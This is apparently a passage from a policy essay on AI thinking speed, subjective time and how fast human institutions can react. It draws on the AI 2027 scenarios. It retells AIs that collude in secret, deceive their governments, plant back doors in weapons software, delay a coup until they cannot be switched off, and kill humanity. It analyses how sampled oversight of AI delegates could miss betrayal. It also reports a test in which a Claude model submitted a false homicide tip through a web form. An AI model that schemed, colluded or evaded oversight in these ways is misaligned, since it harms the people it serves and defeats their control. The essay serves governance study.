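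The American AIs belong to a fictional company, OpenBrain, and the Chinese ones to its rival, DeepCent. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent line of models, up to Safer-4.

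### How fast the AIs in the story think

Agent-4 thinks about 50 times faster than a human in September 2027, so about a year passes for it every week. Agent-5 averages 200 times human speed over the first half of 2028. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, speed falls from 75 times human speed for Safer-3 in February 2028 to 40 times for the much smarter Safer-4 in April, while the number of copies rises from 400,000 to almost a million. People who doubt that AI would bring more wars per year expect better models to slow down in this way.

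Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the Chinese AIs only by how much they speed up AI research. In February 2028, DeepCent's model makes research 150 times faster than it would be with humans alone, while Safer-3 makes it 200 times faster. These figures include time spent waiting for experiments, so they are a poor guide to thinking speed. Earlier in the story, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, makes research only four times faster. The conversions below therefore use the American AIs' thinking speeds for both sides.

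AI 2027 assumes that humans think at ten words a second, four times the pace of conversation. By that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 runs at about 8 times human speed. The fastest commercial service in the earlier comparison produces 750 tokens a second, or about 56 times human speed. That is slightly faster than Agent-4, but the service's model is far less capable.

### When the rivalry begins and ends

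In the race ending, DeepCent-2 becomes slightly superhuman in early 2028 and recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do. The two have different aims, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each then persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so the humans still see a rivalry after the AIs have agreed to cooperate. The arms race lasts until 2029, when the governments agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments expect it to serve both nations, but it pursues the aims of the two AIs instead.

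Events in the slowdown ending take less calendar time. In June 2028, AIs advise both delegations at a summit, which breaks down over whether DeepCent-2 is trustworthy. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and asks for an offer. The two AIs divide up the resources of space roughly according to strength and present their governments with a peace treaty. Consensus-1 will enforce both the treaty and the secret bargain. Factories start making chips that can run only treaty-abiding AIs, and both countries spend several months installing them.

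Kokotajlo later conceded that Agent-4 gives in too easily when the humans shut it down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a version in which it escapes. Agent-4 allies itself with the Chinese model, then offers its services to dozens of governments. In December 2027, the two AIs and an American model, Elara-3, agree to divide up space, but making enough treaty chips takes nearly a year.

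| Storyline | Stretch of time | Calendar time | *s* | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending | DeepCent-2 becomes superhuman until Consensus-1 replaces both AIs | about 18 months, if the replacement comes in mid-2029 | 200 | 300 years |
| Slowdown ending | Safer-4 arrives until the secret bargain | 3 months | 40 | 10 years |
| Slowdown ending | Secret bargain until most chips run Consensus-1 | about 5 months | 40 | 17 years |
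| Escape version | Treaty until most chips run Consensus-1 | 12 months | 50, if Agent-4's speed applies | 50 years |

In the race ending, the rivalry lasts a little over twice as long as in the slowdown ending in calendar time, but eleven times as long in subjective time. Most of that difference comes from the thinking speeds that Kokotajlo and colleagues chose.

Three hundred subjective years is also a long time for one faction to hold together. If upheavals came on average once per 100 subjective years, Agent-5's society would average three in that time, and the formula used earlier gives only a 5 per cent chance of none. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that institutions could rise and fall among the copies within a century of subjective time. Yet the 400,000 copies share a memory and act almost as one mind throughout, so the story assumes much more internal unity than any human state has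 had.

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that the two AIs would make the pact, because Agent-5 is so much stronger than DeepCent's model and they would find it hard to negotiate. Without a pact, Agent-5 would have to outbuild its rival or break into the rival's computers, and these would take very different amounts of calendar time.

### How the dates have moved

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, but their median estimates were later, and they then pushed those back further. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75 per cent in July. At 65 per cent, the progress from automated coding to superintelligence, which the story fits into 2027, would last from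 late 2027 to mid-2029. If the eighteen months of rivalry in the race ending stretched by the same factor, they would become 28 months, or about 460 subjective years at *s* = 200.

Since then the estimates have moved closer again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. They relied on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's progress is about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That would put AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the scenario.

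### The steps of a power shift

In every version, the AIs reach their bargain quickly, but the hardware takes months. Faster thinking shortens only some of the steps in a shift of power.

| Step | Example from the scenarios | What faster thinking does |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberating | Agent-4 thinks for a year every week | Shortens it in proportion to *s* |
| Bargaining | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 divide up space in July 2028 | Shortens it between AIs, but hardly at all when humans must reply |
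| Checking compliance | AIs test each other for hidden aims, while inspectors visit data centres | Shortens the analysis but not the visits |
| Building chips, factories and weapons | Treaty chips take several months to a year | Shortens design and planning only |
| Moving forces | Ships, drones and missiles travel to their targets | Does almost nothing |

Checking compliance is the most mixed of these, because it depends on both thinking and physical work. In the escape version, two AIs take a week to devise and run hundreds of tests on each other that human researchers would have needed months to work out. Checking that a country has switched off its chips takes little thought, but somebody has to go and look. Consensus-1 removes the need for trust by making betrayal physically difficult. In an example from *AI 2027*, a country that breaks the treaty when 30 per cent of its chips are already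 running the new AI would have to fight that 30 per cent as well as everything its rival has. This safeguard grows only as fast as workers can install the chips.

Let *p* be the share of a power shift that is pure thinking when humans carry it out. If the steps follow one after another, then

new duration = old duration × ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

This is the law for the number of decisions per year, rearranged to give the length of a process. Suppose humans take ten years to complete a power shift and spend eight of them thinking and talking, so *p* = 0.8. At *s* = 100, those eight years shrink to 29 days and the shift takes about 2.1 calendar years. At *s* = 1,000, they shrink to three days and the shift takes about 2.0 years.

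In subjective time, the same shift takes about 210 years at *s* = 100 and about 2,000 at *s* = 1,000. Thinking ten times faster shortens the shift by 26 calendar days but lengthens it by about 1,800 subjective years. The AIs would spend almost all of the 2,000 years waiting for the two years of physical work, though they could think about other things meanwhile. A power shift of this kind would feel very slow to fast minds, but its calendar length would depend mostly on construction time.

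The story's figures suggest that 0.8 is a reasonable value for *p*. If coding at 30 times human speed makes research only four times faster, the formula gives a *p* of about 0.78. This estimate is rough, because the coders also outnumber the humans they replace, and Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to diminishing returns.

The share of physical work can shrink, however, because better thinking can remove physical steps in a way that faster thinking of the same quality cannot. With *p* fixed at 0.78, no speed-up could make research more than about four and a half times faster, but Agent-4 makes it 50 times faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the difference to better judgement, because a researcher who picks the right experiments needs fewer of them. They also expect superhuman robot designers to need much less real-world testing than human engineers.

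The formula must also be applied carefully when the steps overlap. If a country builds its factories while its diplomats negotiate, the shift is complete when the longer of the two ends, so faster diplomacy saves no time once building takes longer than negotiating.

### What physical delays feel like to fast minds

A signal through optical fibre takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the planet, and a long-range missile takes about 30 minutes. The table converts these times and those of two slower processes into subjective time at the speeds of Safer-4 and Agent-5, and at 1,000 times human speed.

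| Delay | *s* = 40 | *s* = 200 | *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal across the planet, 100 milliseconds | 4 seconds | 20 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Missile flight, 30 minutes | 20 hours | 4 days | 3 weeks |
| Cargo ship across the Pacific, 2 weeks | 1.5 years | 8 years | 38 years |
| Making an advanced chip, 3 months | 10 years | 50 years | 250 years |

If two factions on opposite sides of the world, both at *s* = 1,000, spent a subjective hour on each message, they could exchange nearly five hundred messages during a missile's half-hour flight. That might be enough to establish that the launch was a mistake and agree on compensation. But they could not call the missile back, and three subjective weeks would not help them evacuate a city, because its people would still have only half an hour.

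The longer delays matter more for how long a balance lasts. A faction at *s* = 1,000 that orders better chips waits 250 subjective years for them, and its rival has the same 250 years to find out and respond. A surprise that depends on new hardware is therefore difficult if the rival can see into the factory.

### If robots did the building

Building times are not fixed either. Hanson's em factories copy themselves within weeks, and *AI 2027* has both countries building robots that build more robots. If machines do the physical work *b* times faster than people, the formula becomes

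new duration = old duration × (*p* / *s* + (1 − *p*) / *b*)

Kokotajlo and colleagues take today's economy to double about every twenty years, and think a robot economy with no outside trade would double in about a year. Suppose, then, that *b* = 20. The two years of physical work in the example would take about five weeks, and at *s* = 1,000 the whole shift would take 39 calendar days, or about 108 subjective years. The objection is correct about calendar time, since a human government would have weeks instead of years, but the shift would still last more than a subjective century.

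If building sped up as much as thinking did, even the AIs would find their world changing quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues speculate that a robot economy might eventually spread like algae and double twice a day. At *s* = 1,000, it would then double every 1.4 subjective years.

But the robots must first be built. In the slowdown ending, the AIs design new robots at superhuman speed, but "the bottleneck is physical", because people must buy, assemble and transport the equipment. The plan is to buy a tenth of America's car factories and convert them, which might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the escape version, treaty chips take nearly a year because the robot boom has barely started. The first shifts of power between AIs would probably happen while *b* was still small, and later ones would be much faster.

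Part of the time spent on construction is really thinking time, because workers wait for drawings, deliveries and decisions. In the scenario, AIs watch every worker through a camera, explain where each part goes and chase every supplier by phone. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, as saying that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They treat the claim with great caution and say they would otherwise have forecast much faster growth. If it is even partly true, *p* is higher for human construction than it seems.

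### If nobody had to build anything

A cyberattack may need no new factories, so *p* could be close to 1. For a power shift that takes humans ten years, the original formula gives these calendar durations:

| Share that is pure thinking (*p*) | At *s* = 100 | At *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1 years | 5.0 years |
| 0.8 | 2.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.95 | 7 months | 6 months |
| 0.99 | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
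| 1 | 5 weeks | 4 days |

At *s* = 1,000, removing the last one per cent of physical work cuts the time from six weeks to four days. It therefore matters more whether a balance of power depends on any hardware at all than whether AIs think 100 or 1,000 times faster than people.

Hacking achieves less in *AI 2027* than this might suggest. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the file containing Agent-2 in under two hours. Six months later, DeepCent is still progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. In the slowdown ending, cyberwarfare is deadlocked once both sides have secured their data centres and have AIs of similar ability. America gains the upper hand only after it has far more computing power, and its attacks then slow Chinese progress by 40 per cent. These are forecasters' assumptions, not observations, and a single serious flaw in the software that both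 sides rely on could make them wrong.

The faster shifts in the stories come from taking over hardware that already exists. In the slowdown ending, the President uses emergency powers to move the chips of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent within weeks, without any extra chips being made. In the escape version, Agent-4 hides back doors in the military software of countries that have let it in, which gives it a hold on weapons those countries took decades to build. But the AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and they choose to bargain because America's larger stock of chips will soon leave them behind.

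Persuasion doesn't require building anything, but it is limited by how fast people can listen. AI 2027 does not assume that an AI could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 lobbies, trades favours and gives good advice, and takes a few months to become a trusted adviser to most senior officials. Running 400,000 copies helps it more than thinking 200 times faster, because the copies can talk to everyone in government on the same afternoon. People also come to trust the AIs because weeks pass without any sign of treachery, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that wait.

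An AI that could act quickly may choose to wait. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but it holds off because the humans might still manage to switch it off and it cares more about reliability than speed. Even after Consensus-1 replaces both rivals, Consensus-1 waits until mid-2030 to kill the humans. The killing comes two and a half calendar years after the possible coup, or 500 subjective years at Agent-5's speed.

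## The Cuban Missile Crisis in 31 hours: why people react in calendar time

The presidents, generals and engineers in *AI 2027* think no faster than people do now, however fast the AIs around them think. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explore how this would affect human decisions by imagining that all the changes between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925.

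Physicists then discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the October 1962 confrontation over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, comes in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. A Soviet submarine captain wrongly believes that war has begun, and the officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk him out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

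In the real crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike on the first day, and they took most of a week to settle on a naval blockade. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different course, "filled with far more risks". He was defending a choice he had helped to make, and his claim cannot be tested. But the President's secret tapes of the meetings confirm the early talk of air strikes.

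### What does not speed up

If everything ran ten times faster, including people's thinking, history would follow the same course with earlier dates. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a world in which technology speeds up but people's thinking does not. They also picture this as a century of normal length, with the same inventions, in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

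Institutions also keep to fixed schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is that it must announce such meetings at least 15 calendar days ahead. If a government had to give 15 days' notice before discussing a dispute among AIs at *s* = 1,000, 41 subjective years would pass for the AIs before the meeting opened.

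Learning by trial and error is slower still, because an institution has to try something, watch it fail and then correct it. In the flash crash of May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators knew this field well, but learning from the crash still took them five years. They brought in new trading rules, which Encyclopedia.pub describes as inadequate when a second crash came in August 2015.

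MacAskill and Moorhouse derive the tenfold compression from the amount of research AIs could do, not from how fast they could think. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to keep growing at least 25-fold a year after it matches human effort, because models become about ten times cheaper to run each year and the hardware for running them grows 2.5-fold. People could therefore fall behind even if every AI thought at human speed.

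A speed-up makes the mismatch worse. Someone who is awake for 16 hours and 40 minutes a day has a thousand waking minutes. That person is awake for an average of ten minutes per subjective day of a mind at *s* = 100, and one minute at *s* = 1,000.

### The reaction window

If a political order lasts *L* years of its members' subjective time, the calendar time people have to react to it is

reaction window = *L* / *s*

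A balance that lasts 50 subjective years gives people five years to react at *s* = 10, six months at 100 and 18 days at 1,000.

The same formula gives the shortest-lived order that people can influence. If people need *R* calendar days to respond, the order must last at least *s* × *R* subjective days. A government that needs three months to respond cannot influence an order of minds running at *s* = 1,000 unless it lasts at least 250 subjective years.

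The window is usually shorter than *L* / *s* because people don't know on the first day that they will need to act. Suppose the 50-year balance looks steady until the last tenth of its life, when one side starts to pull ahead. People then have 18 days to act at *s* = 100 and less than two days at *s* = 1,000.

### How long people have taken

On 6 May 2010 the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the share prices of 500 large American companies, fell 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in it for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices steadied. Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes a statement in which the exchange, CME, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest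 in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports the claim. The pause covered only the E-Mini, and for another quarter of an hour some individual shares traded at absurd prices, a few for a cent.

People responded more slowly. Regulators took five weeks to approve similar pauses for individual shares. The American futures regulator's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (CFTC, 2010) dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the full findings to 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. Prosecutors charged a trader with fraud and market manipulation in April 2015, partly over thousands of orders he had placed just before prices fell.

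In the second case, late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test. Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of those pages had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited destructive actions but not submitting forms.

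Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that no harm followed because the tip had gone to spam and never reached a detective. Nobody had hidden the record, which was in the company's logs all along, but 72 of the 81 days passed before the company noticed it.

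Legislation is even slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through that period, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had not covered.

The table gives the subjective time that AI factions would live through during each of these responses.

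| Human response | Calendar time | At *s* = 100 | At *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause in E-Mini trading | 5 seconds | 8 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Kennedy announces a blockade after learning of the missiles | 6 days | 1.6 years | 16 years |
| Regulators approve pauses for individual shares | 5 weeks | 10 years | 96 years |
| Anthropic finds the false tip and tells the police | 81 days | 22 years | 220 years |
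| Regulators publish their full findings on the crash | 147 days | 40 years | 400 years |
| The AI Act goes from proposal to law | 3.3 years | 330 years | 3,300 years |
| Prosecutors bring charges over the crash | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |

If a balance lasted 50 subjective years at *s* = 100, people would have time for everything in the table except the AI Act and the criminal charges. At *s* = 1,000, they would have time only for the automatic pause and a decision like Kennedy's.

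These cases may make people look slower than they would be in an emergency. Nobody at Anthropic was waiting for a false tip, and legislators had no deadline. Governments also move much faster when they already have the powers they need. Kennedy needed no new law to send ships. In 2026, American officials used existing export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, although Fortune (2026) noted in July that they worked with few rules and little transparency.

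### Backing one AI faction against another

For centuries Britain supported the other European powers against any one that threatened to dominate the continent. In 1914 it declared war on Germany a week after the first declaration of war, which is quick for a government. Its first troops reached the front in time to affect the outcome because the fighting went on for years.

Suppose a human government tried the same policy with AI factions, by supplying the weaker one with chips, electricity or network access. It might notice the danger in ten days, decide in a week as Britain did, and deliver in a month. Those 47 days fit inside the six-month window at *s* = 100, but they would not if the danger became visible only in the last tenth of that window. At *s* = 1,000, the help would arrive about 80 subjective years after the balance was lost.

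The government would also be acting on outdated information. A week-old report about a faction at *s* = 1,000 describes the faction as it was 19 subjective years earlier. A minister who used it to choose a partner would be like an American president choosing allies in 1962 from dispatches written in 1943, when the Soviet Union was an ally and Germany and Japan were enemies.

Factions that knew how slowly people act could exploit the delay. If a parliament needed 80 days to approve a shipment of chips, a faction could plan a takeover that took only 70, or start one on the first day of the summer recess. People could still support the weaker side if they had arranged help in advance that required no new decision. For instance, they could sell chips to every faction on equal terms and cap the share any one faction may hold.

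### Whether only calendar time counts

People planning a response can almost ignore subjective time and just ask how many days they have, but subjective time can affect how well the response works. In a six-month window, the factions have five subjective years to anticipate what people will do if *s* = 10, and five hundred if *s* = 1,000. People could draw up the same sanctions with the same care in both cases, and find in the second that the factions had prepared for every version of them. The extra centuries would help the factions less if they had nothing new to learn about people's plans, so secrecy would help the slower side more than it usually does in politics.

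The window can also be longer than a first guess at *L* suggests. When a shift of power depends on building chips or factories, the bottleneck formula applies, and the window lasts about as long as the construction. People who want a usable window therefore have a reason to keep the balance of power dependent on things that take time to build and that inspectors can see.

Calendar time would lose some of its hold on people if AIs could do part of the responding for them.

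### Faster advice

AI advisers would help most by noticing problems sooner. A program that read Anthropic's test logs as they came in could probably have flagged the false tip within minutes and drafted a message to the police, which would have removed most of the 81 days. If advisers noticed the problem, analyzed it and drafted the response, and a cabinet needed only a day to decide, people could respond to any order at *s* = 1,000 that lasted more than 2.7 subjective years, instead of the 220 implied by the false tip's 81 days.

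That day is hard to shorten. A ten-page briefing takes about twenty minutes to read, which is two subjective weeks for a faction at *s* = 1,000, and that is before anyone has discussed it. A cabinet that decides in a day would also be moving at the pace that Robert Kennedy thought would have been more dangerous in 1962. Better advice might make up for having less time. An adviser could have made the case for a blockade within the first hour, but someone would still have had to persuade a room full of people who favoured an air strike. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers to help significantly, but still expect human brains and institutional schedules to slow decisions down.

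Governments may also be slow to use the advice they can get. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that civil servants working on sensitive subjects in the United States and Britain could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Officials already pass over impartial experts in favour of advisers they know or who share their ideology. They might treat AI advice the same way, or choose systems that flatter them. Unlike reading speed, many of these delays can be removed in advance if governments change procurement rules, protect confidential data and train staff.

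A government that relies on AI advisers also needs to know whose side they are on. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI that advises the American government secretly agrees to work with a rival Chinese AI against the humans. A cabinet with a day to decide has no time to investigate its adviser, so it has to do that beforehand.

### Responses agreed in advance

People decided on the five-second pause of 2010 long before the crash, by writing down a condition and a response that a computer then applied at the speed of the market. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes a similar trigger for AI, a clearly defined point that marks the start of rapid AI-driven progress, such as the day AIs do half the work of machine-learning researchers. The trigger is meant to stop people from getting used to each small advance and never agreeing that something serious has begun. Governments could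 also attach responses to it.

The trading pause was triggered by a price, which a computer can measure exactly. It was also brief and reversible, so a false alarm would have stopped trading for only five seconds. A rule about AI politics might lack these features. For example, a rule that cut off a faction's electricity "when it prepares an attack" would depend on judging intentions, and a faction could keep its preparations just below whatever threshold people chose. A faction could also fake evidence to trigger the rule against a rival.

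Irreversible responses are much more dangerous to automate. If the Soviet submarine had carried a device that fired the torpedo whenever its crew lost contact and came under apparent attack, Arkhipov could not have stopped the launch by persuading anyone. A sensible division is to let computers pause things, such as chip transfers or changes to weapons software, and leave anything that destroys them to people. Pauses must also be long enough to be useful. Five seconds was enough for traders and their programs, but a cabinet that wanted a day to think would need a day-long pause during which the factions could not act.

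Some agreements are possible only early on. The United States and China could promise now that whichever of them wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it has no reason to agree. Human governments would also have to agree early to support whichever AI faction is weaker, because a government whose own AI was ahead would not sign such a pact.

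People can write rules only for what they foresee. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that anyone in 1925, however hard they tried, could have foreseen many of the major problems of the following century. Stock exchanges have had many crashes, but nobody has seen a balance of power among AIs collapse.

### Letting trusted AIs respond

People could go further and authorise AIs to act for them within agreed limits, for example to move defensive software or release reserves of computing power. The response would then happen at the factions' own speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it makes sense to leave problems that only arise late to a superintelligence with the right aims. But they object that before such an AI exists, a group of people could seize a country with the help of less capable AIs, and might then control a better AI that came later.

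People check these delegates at human speed. Suppose a delegate at *s* = 1,000 takes one important decision per subjective week, which is about 143 per calendar day, and writes ten pages on each. Seven people reading full time could just about keep up. But each report takes twenty minutes to read, and the delegate takes two more decisions in that time. Extra readers can cover more reports, but they can't shorten the twenty minutes between receiving a report and judging it.

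If people read only one report in twenty, they have a 95 per cent chance of missing a single betrayal. A record of good conduct on small matters would not reassure them much. Honest reports are easy to verify only when the delegate's actions leave evidence that can be checked independently, such as electricity meter readings.

A second AI could read every report at the delegate's speed. It should not be a copy of the delegate, because a copy would share its flaws, and people would have to be sure that the two AIs could not make a deal. People would still need to check the second AI, though perhaps only once, at their own pace, before either AI began work. The test logs from July suggest how easily people neglect even this. Reading its models' logs is part of Anthropic's work, yet it took ten weeks to find an invented murder tip.

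A delegate would also have to be strong enough to restrain the factions, which would make it one of the strongest factions itself. Appointing it would amount to permanently backing one AI against the others, without the chance to switch sides that makes balancing attractive.

### Slowing the AIs down

Halving *s*, the speed at which the factions' leaders think, doubles the time people have to react, provided that the leaders' thinking sets the pace.

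The leaders might benefit from a speed limit too. Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of the em era, where each party makes a sensible choice but everybody ends up worse off. His account of bosses who pay to out-think each other suggests how this could happen. If one side in a negotiation doubles its speed, it gains an advantage, but if both do, each pays twice as much and neither gains.

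Enforcing such a limit would be difficult because a few fast minds are enough to conduct politics. If the hardware an em needs is proportional to its speed, ten leaders at *s* = 1,000 use as much as ten thousand ems at human speed. That is one per cent of the computing power used by a population of a million human-speed ems, and a faction could probably hide it.

Efforts in 2026 to slow the development of new models postpone the day when fast AIs begin to do politics, but they don't give people more time to react after that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to get through the present stretch safely. He announces that Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks,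 from November to January. He describes this delay as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks.

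Amodei's essay also proposes a waiting period, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's estimates assume that companies apply the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research comes later by | Automation of nearly all office work comes later by |
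|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions, and the longer wait is measured from January 2027. Even so, five months is about as long as regulators took to explain the flash crash. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic's offer slows it to about 85 km/h.

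Counting only the days the six-week delay adds undervalues it, because its stated purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the model. If six weeks of security work keeps one faction's model out of another's hands, it could be worth more to people than three extra days. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Only the company's staff and outside evaluators could say whether that was the case.

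Ordinary politics would need a delay of years. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency from AI companies and spreading power among more companies and countries. Fourteen years is long enough to take a law like the AI Act from proposal to force four times, and lawmakers could learn from each attempt. Lifland argues that such a delay would probably need an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. In the letter that Fortune reported the same month, AI workers wrote that the world lacked "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them.
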